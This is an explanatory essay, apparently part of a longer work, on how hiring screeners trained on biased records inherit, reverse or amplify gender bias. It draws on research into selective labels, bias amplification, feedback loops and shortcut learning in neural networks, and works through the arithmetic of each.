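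St George's also had a better record than most of its rivals. Students with non-European names made up 12% of its intake, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, according to *A Blot on the Profession*. Medical schools did not record applicants' race, so nobody could tell whether Westminster's lower figure came from unfair selection or from a different mix of applicants. The Commission could find the penalties at St George's because they were written into a program.

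### Performance records exist only for people who got the job

One way to avoid copying managers is to train the screener on how well people did the job. Li and colleagues found some support for using a label that depends less on the recruiter's opinion. They compared two models' scores with the later performance ratings and promotions of a small group of people the firm had hired. The model trained to predict who would be hired after an interview tracked these outcomes better than the model trained to imitate recruiters' choices of whom to interview.

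But a company has no performance records for the people it rejected, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Li and colleagues filled this gap for applicants without interviews by using the outcomes of similar people, but this works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of getting into the records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because people whom experts find easy to reject never appear in the labelled data. For instance, the unfair managers hired no unqualified women, so their company has no evidence about how such women would do.

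Interviewers may also have noticed things that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, in that case, we can use the records to narrow down how well a model would perform on all applicants, but we need further assumptions to get a single answer.

Selective labels can even make a model favour the group that managers discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a manager hires an applicant if

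$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, U, R] \ge c + \tau R$$

Here $Y$ is how well the person would perform, $X$ is what the records contain, and $U$ is what the manager noticed but did not record. $R$ is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The manager requires at least $c$ from everyone and an extra $\tau$ from the disadvantaged group. As $\tau$ grows, members of that group need a stronger $U$ to be hired, so those hired are better than one would expect from their records. A model trained only on $X$ and $R$ therefore predicts higher performance for members of the group than for other people with the same records.

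Suppose the unfair managers could see who was qualified, but the model's only input is gender. Suppose also that everyone who is qualified performs well. The result then depends on which label the company chooses and whose records it uses.

| Label | Records used | Rate for men | Rate for women | Model favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed well | People hired | 250 of 300 (83%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | Women |
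| Hired | All applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | Men |
| Hired and performed well | All applicants | 250 of 500 (50%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | Men |

Rambachan and Roth call the first result bias reversal and the other two bias inheritance. A company can easily choose the last training label by accident. If it records successful employees as "yes" and everyone else as "no", it counts every rejected applicant as a failure.

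The researchers tested the argument on New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. Officers had recorded their reasons for each stop, and the researchers withheld these reasons from the final models so that they served as $U$. They kept only the stops that led to a search, then discarded the results of some searches, as if those searches had never happened, to simulate officers with a chosen degree of bias against Black people. As that bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models that predicted whether officers would search someone, or would search and find something, put more of them there. The features were real but the bias was simulated, so the test shows that the mechanism can operate in realistic data but does not show how often it does.

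Bias reversal does not make a model fair or accurate. In the example, the model predicts that every woman will perform well, although only half of the female applicants are qualified. The reversal also depends on managers rating performance without bias after hiring. If the model does not receive gender and can only partly infer it from other features, the bias can favor either women or men.

### A model that did better than its teachers

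Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that a model trained on biased decisions can be fairer than the people who made them, if those people were inconsistent. A recruiter who usually rejects a certain kind of applicant may interview a few when in a good mood, or a more lenient colleague may interview them instead. Those chance interviews provide evidence about applicants whom a perfectly consistent recruiter would never have met.

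In his model, recruiters choose between two types of applicant. The type they dislike passes interviews with probability $p_1$, and the type they favour passes with a lower probability $p_0$. They pick the disliked type a fraction $q$ of the time, which is at most half. The label is "yes" only for people who were interviewed and passed. A model trained on these records learns to pick the disliked type if

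$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0$$

Suppose the disliked type passes 60% of the time and the favoured type 30%. If recruiters pick the disliked type in 40% of cases, they pick a disliked candidate who passes in 24% of cases and a favoured candidate who passes in 18%. The model then always picks the better type, and the pass rate rises from 42% to 60%. If recruiters pick the disliked type in only 20% of cases, those figures become 12% and 24%. The model then always picks the worse type, and the pass rate falls from 36% to 30%.

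If both types are equally good, the condition holds only when $q$ is more than half, and it never is when recruiters are biased. Inconsistency can therefore help a group that is clearly better than the one recruiters favour, but not women who are only as good as the men. Cowgill adds that if interviewers also mark down the disliked type heavily enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview will help.

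He tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, with "received an offer" as the label. During the experiment, the model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these 800 got an interview automatically, and recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

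Recruiters on their own interviewed about half of the applicants the model approved. The automatic interviews added another 30%, whom recruiters would have rejected, and 37% of them passed. The added applicants were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than people chosen by both the model and the recruiters, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those who joined the company produced 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more code than colleagues whom recruiters had picked from the same pool. The gains came from less conventional applicants, including women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges and people without a referral.

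Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the model found good applicants whom recruiters had missed. The evidence for Cowgill's explanation is weaker. He reports that the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past, but the 2020 draft has only an empty heading where that analysis should be. The experiment also covered only one job at one company, and it provided no evidence about good applicants whom both the model and the recruiters rejected.

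Cowgill's result and Rambachan and Roth's can both be true, even though his model used the kind of label that they found passes on bias. They compared models trained on the decisions of more and less biased people, while he compared one model with the recruiters it would replace. A model can inherit some of the recruiters' bias and still be less biased than they were, so a penalty inside a model does not show that the penalised group is worse off than it was with recruiters. Amazon's tool marked down the word "women's", but nobody has published a comparison with how Amazon's recruiters treated the same résumés.

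Cowgill also warns that a good fit to past decisions can be a bad sign. Consistently biased recruiters are easy to predict, so a model of their decisions scores well and repeats their bias. Inconsistent recruiters are harder to predict, and their records leave more room for improvement. This advantage may not last once a company adopts a screener, because the screener applies the same rule every time and recruiters may become more uniform too. They agreed with 60% of the model's choices (leaving aside applicants who had withdrawn) when they didn't know about the model, and with 85% when they knew what it had chosen. A company that retrains its screener on such decisions will have fewer chance interviews to learn from.

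## How a tilt in the records becomes a list of men only

A screener's recommendations can be more one-sided than the records it learned from. Researchers call this bias amplification. In the example with the unfair managers, 50 of the 350 people they hired (14%) were women, but the most accurate model of their decisions recommended no women. If women had also made up 14% of its recommendations, the model would only have reproduced the tilt.

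Even without a fault in the model, a tilt in the hiring records can grow when a company turns scores into yes-or-no decisions or takes only the top-ranked applicants.

### A 20% chance becomes a flat no

Suppose the model first gives each applicant a probability of being hired. In the example, this is 100% for a qualified man, 20% for an unqualified man or a qualified woman, and 0% for an unqualified woman. These probabilities match the records. Added up, they predict 300 male hires and 50 female ones, so women still make up

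$$\frac{250 \times 0.2}{250 \times 1 + 250 \times 0.2 + 250 \times 0.2} = \frac{50}{350} \approx 14\%$$

If the company recommends only people with a probability above 50%, it recommends none of the 250 qualified women. The managers hired 50 of them, but the model can't distinguish those 50 from the other 200.

Lowering the cut-off would not help much. Qualified women and unqualified men have the same score, so any cut-off low enough to include those women also includes those men.

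A cut-off has the largest effect when one group scores just above it and the other just below. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness across overlapping groups, proves that the gap in decisions can be close to 100 percentage points when the gap in probabilities is close to zero. With a cut-off of 50%, if every man scores 51% and every woman 49%, the list contains only men. The same cut-off can also hide a tilt, since everyone gets a "yes" if men score 95% and women 60%.

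Weak evidence makes one-sided decisions more likely. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studied the most accurate possible classifier on simple artificial data. When the features did little to separate two labels and 75% of cases had the same label, the classifier predicted that label nearly every time. The paper also showed that correcting this kind of amplification always makes the classifier less accurate. But if the labels are biased, the lower accuracy may not hurt the company, because a rule that matches the unfair decisions less closely can be better at finding qualified people.

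### The top of a ranking

Companies often rank applicants and interview the first few. At the company with unfair managers, the 250 qualified men would fill the top 250 places, so any shortlist of 250 or fewer would be all male.

A milder preference can have nearly the same effect. Suppose men and women are equally able, with ability following a bell curve, and the model measures it perfectly except that it adds one standard deviation to every man's score. Women are 20% of the applicants, and the company shortlists the top 5%. The lowest score on the shortlist, $t$, then satisfies

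$$0.2\,[1-\Phi(t)] + 0.8\,[1-\Phi(t-1)] = 0.05$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. A woman needs an ability of $t$ and a man only $t-1$. The solution is $t \approx 2.545$, which 0.55% of the women and 6.1% of the men reach. Out of 1,000 applicants, that is about one of the 200 women and 49 of the 800 men, so women are about 2% of the shortlist:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.0055}{0.05} \approx 0.022$$

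If the shortlist has five names, the chance that all five are men is roughly $0.978^5$, or 90%. Without the added score, it would be $0.8^5$, or 33%. A single list of five men is weak evidence of bias, since a fair ranking of this pool would produce one a third of the time. Many such lists in a row would be much stronger evidence.

The table gives the share of women on the shortlist under other assumptions.

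| Added to men's scores | Shortlist | Women's share if they are 20% of applicants | Women's share if they are 50% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any length | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | Top 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 1 standard deviation | Top half | 8% | 31% |
| 1 standard deviation | Top 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 standard deviation | Top 1% | 1% | 5% |

Even in an evenly split pool, women make up only about 10% of the top 5% of applicants. The same bonus matters more as the shortlist gets stricter, because the number of people on a bell curve drops off faster and faster towards its end. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and a real model is unlikely to give every man the same bonus.

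Small bonuses can also add up over repeated selections. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) describes a 1996 simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich of a company that began with equal numbers of men and women at every level. The simulation added 5% to men's scores in twice-yearly evaluations. After ten years, women held 30% of the posts at the second-highest level and 25% at the highest.

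### Amplification in photographs and biographies

The first well-known measurements came from image labelling. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label the activity and gender of the person in a photograph. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84% in the model's labels for new ones. For the activity "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% to 100%.

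The majority gender's share rose by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had more than 70%. In a second dataset, which linked gender to objects such as forks and keyboards, the average rise was 3.6 points. But only 46% of the activities in the first dataset showed any amplification. The task was also hard, and the model labelled the activity and its roles correctly only about 24% of the time. Because the model could infer so little from the picture, guessing by gender could help it.

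Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, used the same photographs to measure how much of this amplification came from forcing the model to pick one answer. Amplification averaged 9.7 points in the model's top answers and 3.2 points in its probabilities. When they removed nearly all of the tilt from the probabilities, amplification in the top answers fell by only 31%, so most of it seems to have come from picking a single answer. The rest was already in the probabilities, unlike in the example with the unfair managers. The researchers suspected overfitting but did not establish the cause.

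De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, found a related effect in a task closer to recruiting. They collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, removed the sentence that gave the occupation, and trained models to predict it from the rest. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest model recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women's share of the surgeons it recognised was

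$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 11.6\%$$

The researchers call this compounding imbalance. They proved that it happens whenever the less common gender in an occupation is also the one the model recognises less often. This was the usual pattern, and it also worked against men in mostly female occupations. The pattern weakened but persisted after they deleted names and pronouns.

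A recruiter who used such a model to search for surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men. However, the calculation covers only surgeons the model correctly identified, and the labels recorded people's occupations rather than whether anyone had hired them.

Hiring often uses several filters in a row. If three filters each recognised men and women at these rates, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%, then 9.2%, then 7.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which only the people recognised in one round entered the next, and the imbalance kept growing.

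### When the tilt does not grow

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used controlled experiments to test when models amplify bias. They sorted images into two classes and created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images, which let them set exactly how strongly group predicted class. The trained models consistently amplified a partial link between group and class, but had nothing to amplify when the two were unlinked.

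Another experiment used blends of two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. Models amplified the link between class and group when the group was much easier to see than the class, and weakened it when the group was harder to see. If the same holds for résumés, amplification is most likely where gender is obvious and evidence of ability is hard to extract. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used only images and two classes.

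Leino and colleagues found that models trained on too few examples tend to give too much weight to features that only weakly predict the label, and that developers can correct this without losing accuracy. If most of these weak features point towards the same label, the model predicts that label too often, even when both labels are equally common in the training data. A résumé could easily contain many words that each weakly suggest the applicant is male.

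Some models reproduce a tilt even though they give yes-or-no answers. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 30% of the dogs in their training images as cats. A network trained until it fitted every label then called roughly 30% of new dogs cats, although "dog" would always have been the better guess. A screener that behaved this way would recommend about a fifth of the qualified women among the unfair managers' applicants, instead of none.

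A poor comparison can make a model seem to amplify a bias in its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined Stable Diffusion, an image generator that seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation. Some of its training captions mentioned gender, but the researchers' prompts did not. When the comparison included only captions that left gender out, the generator did not amplify the link. Likewise, it makes sense to compare a screener for engineers with the company's past engineering hires rather than its whole workforce.

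The choice of measure matters too. Zhao and colleagues compared the gender mix among people with a given label. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, objected that this measure mixes different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is. Later work often compares gaps between groups instead. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English learners, defines amplification as

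$$\text{BiasAmp}(f) = \Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{data}}$$

For hiring, each $\Delta$ can be the percentage of men with a "yes" minus the percentage of women with a "yes". The two measures can give different results, as the earlier examples show.

| Example | Women's share of "yes" labels | Women's share of recommendations | Gap in the records | Gap in the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
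| Accurate records, one test | 10% | 0% | 80 points | 100 points |
| Unfair managers | 14% | 0% | 50 points | 50 points |

By the second measure, the model trained on the unfair managers' records does not amplify the bias. It recommends 250 people where the managers hired 350, and the rates for men and women both fall by ten points, so the gap between them stays the same. But the rate for women falls from 10% to zero, and an audit that checked only the gap would miss that the model recommends no women.

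There is little direct evidence from real recruiting. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a model suggests 100 candidates for each job and recruiters can use or ignore the list. Women's chance of being on the list was 0.64 times men's. When recruiters skipped the list and searched for themselves, women's chance of hearing from them was 0.81 times men's. When recruiters looked at the list first, the figure was 0.85, although recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for.

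These gaps are far smaller than in the one-point bonus calculation, where women's chance was 0.09 times men's. The top of the list was also slightly more balanced than the whole list, with a ratio of 0.70, while a uniform bonus for men would have made it less balanced. The ratios do not adjust for differences in qualifications or in the jobs people wanted, so they do not show how much of the gap was unfair.

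### When the model's choices become the next records

Jobindex did not retrain its model during the 27 months of the study. If a company retrains its screener on decisions the screener influenced, feedback can increase the tilt further. This requires at least one more round of training, whereas amplification can happen the first time anyone uses a model.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) measured how much a model exaggerates a tilt in its training data, and how much the tilt grows when the model is retrained partly on its own labels. They used Zhao and colleagues' photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people shown were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. They then repeatedly added new photographs, some labelled by humans and some by the model, and retrained the model each time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied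 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the increase from 70% had therefore happened before any feedback.

Feedback does not always run out of control. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with the model's labels, and that training never adds more than $\delta$ to the tilt already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, if $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does, the total amplification stays below

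$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is $2\delta$ when people supply half the new labels and $5\delta$ when they supply a fifth. In a test on animal pictures, where the model mostly reproduced the proportions in its data, the share labelled "dog" rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

The limit holds only if people whom the model has not influenced keep supplying labels. A company that interviews only the applicants its screener recommends has no such labels. If the unfair managers' company hired only from the model's list and then trained a new model on only those hires, the records would contain no successful women. Even a model that reproduced these records exactly would then recommend only men.

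## Why training favours the easy feature

Ordinary training reinforces any feature that lowers average loss, so a model will tend to use gender if gender predicts the label. Premise 2 also includes a stronger claim, that training favours features that are easy to extract, sometimes over features that predict the label better. If that is true, a screener could prefer men even when the records contain better evidence of ability.

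### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. On a résumé, the word "women's" before "chess club" is probably very available, because the model only has to detect one word. Evidence that someone can design a good database is probably less available, because it may be spread over three job descriptions that the model has to combine.

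The researchers generated artificial data so that they could vary the two properties independently. Each example was built from two numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature, and each number tended to be positive for one label and negative for the other. The sign of the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut feature was right no more often than that. The researchers then multiplied each number by its own scaling factor and spread both over 100 inputs. A larger factor made a feature more available without changing how well it predicted the label.

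A model that uses the shortcut is not necessarily making a mistake. When the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier may rely on the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore compared each model with that classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance measures how much more closely a model's decisions follow the shortcut than the core feature, across a grid of 900 test points. A positive bias means the model uses the shortcut more than its predictive value justifies.

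When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. They favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, if it was scaled up enough. For example, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time produced a bias when its scaling factor was 64 times larger. Deeper networks were more biased.

Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, were relatively unbiased in these experiments. A neural network passes such sums through one or more hidden layers, usually with a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. One hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to create a bias towards the easy feature.

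Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this result for very wide two-layer networks. A ReLU network always leans towards the more available of two equally predictive features, whereas scaling a feature up in a linear network creates no preference for it. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

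The researchers found the same tendency in images, including Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became a better predictor of the type of bird, the network did much worse on birds with the "wrong" background, while an optimal classifier's performance would have changed far less. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped. But none of these experiments used text, so they do not show that gender is more available than ability in a résumé.

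### How one feature holds back another

The loss function helps explain why an easy feature can slow the learning of a harder one. Let the label $y$ be 1 for a good performer and −1 for a poor one, and let $f$ be the model's score, expressed as log-odds. The margin $m = yf$ is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss on one record is

$$\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

This is the loss introduced earlier, written in terms of the margin. In a linear model, the score is a sum of features $x_j$ multiplied by weights $w_j$. Each record then pulls on the weight $w_j$ by

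$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \sigma(-m)\, y\, x_j, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.10 at a margin of 2.2 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. A record that the model already gets right with high confidence therefore has almost no effect on the weights, whichever feature the model used.

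Suppose a company has 1,000 accurate records, half of them for good performers. Gender matches the performance label in 900 of them. Evidence of ability in the résumés matches the label in all 1,000, but the feature that encodes it is a tenth the size of the gender feature.

At the start, every margin is zero. The 900 matching records pull the gender weight up and the 100 exceptions pull it down, for a net pull of $0.5 \times (900 - 100) = 400$. The pull on the ability weight is $0.5 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 50$, so the gender weight grows eight times as fast.

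Now suppose the gender weight has reached 2.2 and the model has learned almost nothing about ability. The 900 matching records each pull by 0.1 and the 100 exceptions by 0.9. These pulls cancel out for gender, so its weight stops growing. For ability they still add up, but only to $(90 + 90) \times 0.1 = 18$, which is 36% of the original pull. In general, if gender fits a share $q$ of the records, the fraction of the original pull on ability that remains is $4q(1-q)$.

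| Share of records that gender fits | Margin at which gender stops growing | Pull left for learning ability |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.4% |

A moderate tilt slows the learning of ability, and an extreme one nearly stops it.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient is the full set of pulls on the weights, and a dominant feature leaves little of it for the others. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training pictures, but brightness alone was enough to get every label right. The network scored 100% on new pictures with the same changes and 43.2% on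 untouched ones, which is worse than guessing.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be how strongly the trained network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

In a screener, strengthening the gender feature would then make the trained model respond less to ability. The researchers proved that starvation occurs in a simplified network where two features differ in strength and their learning is linked. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem doesn't show which is responsible.

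Pezeshki and colleagues also tested a case involving gender, training a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time for blond men. With a different penalty during training, accuracy for blond men rose to 83.2% on the same data, so the pictures contained enough information for the network to do much better.

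They illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every example right by following the arrows, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, although the games in the book could teach it. In their view, learning the arrows does no harm in itself, and the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess. They add that starvation can be useful, because neglecting weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature also works on new data.

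### What the exceptions teach

In the example with 1,000 records, half the remaining training signal comes from the 100 exceptions, who are strong female candidates and weak male ones. A model can fit these records by learning about ability, or by memorising them using irrelevant details such as a postcode or an unusual font.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that even a linear model may memorise training examples. They gave it 1,000 artificial examples with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label, another was ten times larger but matched only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but after 50,000 passes it still scored below 40% on a test in which the large input matched the label only 10% of the time.

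The model used the shortcut for most examples and the noise for the exceptions. Puli and colleagues traced this to a known property of the logistic loss. When a linear model can fit every training example, continued training moves it towards the solution that reaches a given margin on all of them with the smallest weights. A large shortcut needs only a small weight, and with enough noise inputs, fitting a few exceptions also takes only small weights. Using the shortcut and the noise together can therefore take smaller weights than using the feature that is always right.

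Simple models are therefore not always safe. The linear models in Hermann and colleagues' experiments had no feature that was always right and no noise to memorise, whereas a screener that uses thousands of words has plenty of noise. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a further cause in linear networks trained with a different loss, squared error. The networks learned features shared by most of the training examples faster, and those features kept more influence after training if the examples within each group varied enough. This happened even when the researchers penalised large margins, so the preference for small weights is not the only cause.

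### Simplicity bias

Many researchers had regarded a preference for simple rules as a strength, because it seemed to explain why large networks, which could memorise their training data, often do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong the preference could be.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the labels. A simple feature needs only one piece, for example when all values above zero have one label and all values below zero have the other. A complex feature needs several because the labels alternate in bands. In experiments using this measure, networks trained on data with one simple feature and many complex ones relied only on the simple one, even when there were 249 complex features that each predicted the label perfectly.

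The most relevant result for premise 2 came from adding noise to the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features still predicted it every time. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Without that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The bias towards the simple feature had lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data, and adjusting the training settings did not help.

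These features were artificial, unlike those in a real résumé. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

### A theorem about a shortcut and a harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the whole course of training in a mathematical model. Each example has $d$ inputs, all either 1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

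$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is 1 if the two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither input alone predicts the label. Hiring can involve rules of this kind. A senior applicant may suit a senior post and a junior applicant a junior post, so neither the applicant's experience nor the level of the post is enough to determine whether they fit.

The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$. The remaining inputs are noise. Examples where the shortcut matches the label form the majority group, and the rest, a share $\lambda$ of the data, form the minority group. In the hiring example, the minority group would be women who are good candidates and men who are poor ones, rather than women in general.

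The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and it sees new examples every time. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the weights of each unit line up so that the unit pushes the output in the direction of the shortcut.
2. The shortcut's weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow too, but from a much smaller start. By the end of this phase, the network predicts from the shortcut alone.
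3. For most of the remaining training, the shortcut grows more slowly because the majority examples already have large margins. For the same reason, little pull is left for the XOR rule, which hardly grows at all.

With high probability, the accuracies at the end of these phases satisfy

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

for a large constant $C$. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. Without the shortcut, a similar amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR. The theorem describes the network at that point, and makes no claim about training that continues for much longer.

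The theorem also requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority share must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The calculation with 1,000 records helps explain why. The shortcut stops growing at a margin of $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where the pulls of the two groups balance. As exceptions become rarer, this margin increases, and the shortcut can keep growing until the end of the period the theorem covers. A company has a fixed number of records and a fixed share of exceptions, so the theorem can't directly establish what its screener will learn.

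The evidence is preliminary but more encouraging when the minority share stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs, the shortcut still dominated in a run where 10% of the examples were exceptions to it. With larger shares of exceptions, the shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised network with one unit. There the weight for the XOR rule eventually overtakes the shortcut, growing at a rate of

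$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the overtaking takes more than four times as long when exceptions are rarer. There is still no proof for a full network.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in experiments. The network learned the intended rule more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more predictive. But as long as it kept receiving new examples, it eventually learned the rule perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, slower learning led to worse final performance. Employers face this limit because they can't produce new hiring records on demand.

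### Networks may know more than they use

The main objection to these accounts is that networks often learn the intended feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with the bird pictures. They trained a network normally and measured its accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land. Then they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and tested the same network again.

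| Share of training pictures in which background matched bird | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds about equally well in all three cases. They did badly on the normal pictures because they gave more weight to the background than to the bird.

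These networks had already learned from a large collection of other photographs, which may have taught them what birds look like. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without this earlier training. They used images like some of those in Shah and colleagues' experiments, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture that was harder to classify. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the researchers could recover the harder feature from the network's internal values almost as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone could identify it. When the digit always matched, the network got every image in the worst group wrong. The researchers could still recover the harder feature in two of the three datasets, but not in the one that paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks, where the two features differed most in difficulty.

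This is compatible with the results of Shah and colleagues, who studied what determines the network's answers, because a feature can be present in the internal values without influencing the output. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that a well-known method of improving worst-group accuracy also works largely by changing how the last layer weighs the features, rather than by producing better features.

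This finding has limits. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) concluded from a theoretical analysis that ordinary training learns the intended features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. A duck is easy to recognise in a picture, but a résumé is much noisier evidence of ability, since people exaggerate and leave things out. Gender, meanwhile, may predict the label quite consistently in biased records. A screener could therefore fail to learn to recognise ability properly, as well as giving it too little weight.

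A screener that has learned to recognise good engineers still ranks able women too low if it gives more weight to gender. Its ability to recognise good engineers matters mostly for repairs, because a company may be able to keep most of the network and retrain only its last layer.

### How much of this the hiring case needs

A screener can prefer men even if it has no bias towards easy features. When a programming test was the only evidence of ability, even a perfect learner would have recommended every man and no woman. The most accurate model of the unfair managers' decisions also used gender.

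Puli and colleagues distinguish tasks where a shortcut adds information from tasks where it doesn't. In the first kind, even the best predictor for the training data uses the shortcut. In the second kind, such as naming someone's hair colour from a picture, the picture already determines the answer, so if a model still uses a shortcut, the training method is at fault. No résumé fully determines how well someone will do a job, so gender will usually add some information in biased records.

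A bias towards easy features matters more when the records contain better evidence. Adding a work sample to the programming test raised the best rule's accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, and the rule then found 32 good women instead of none. A linear model that received gender and the two results as separate inputs would learn the better rule with enough training, because its loss has a single lowest point. A network that had to assess the work sample from raw text might rely on gender instead. That would make it only 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the better rule, but it would miss all 32 of those women.

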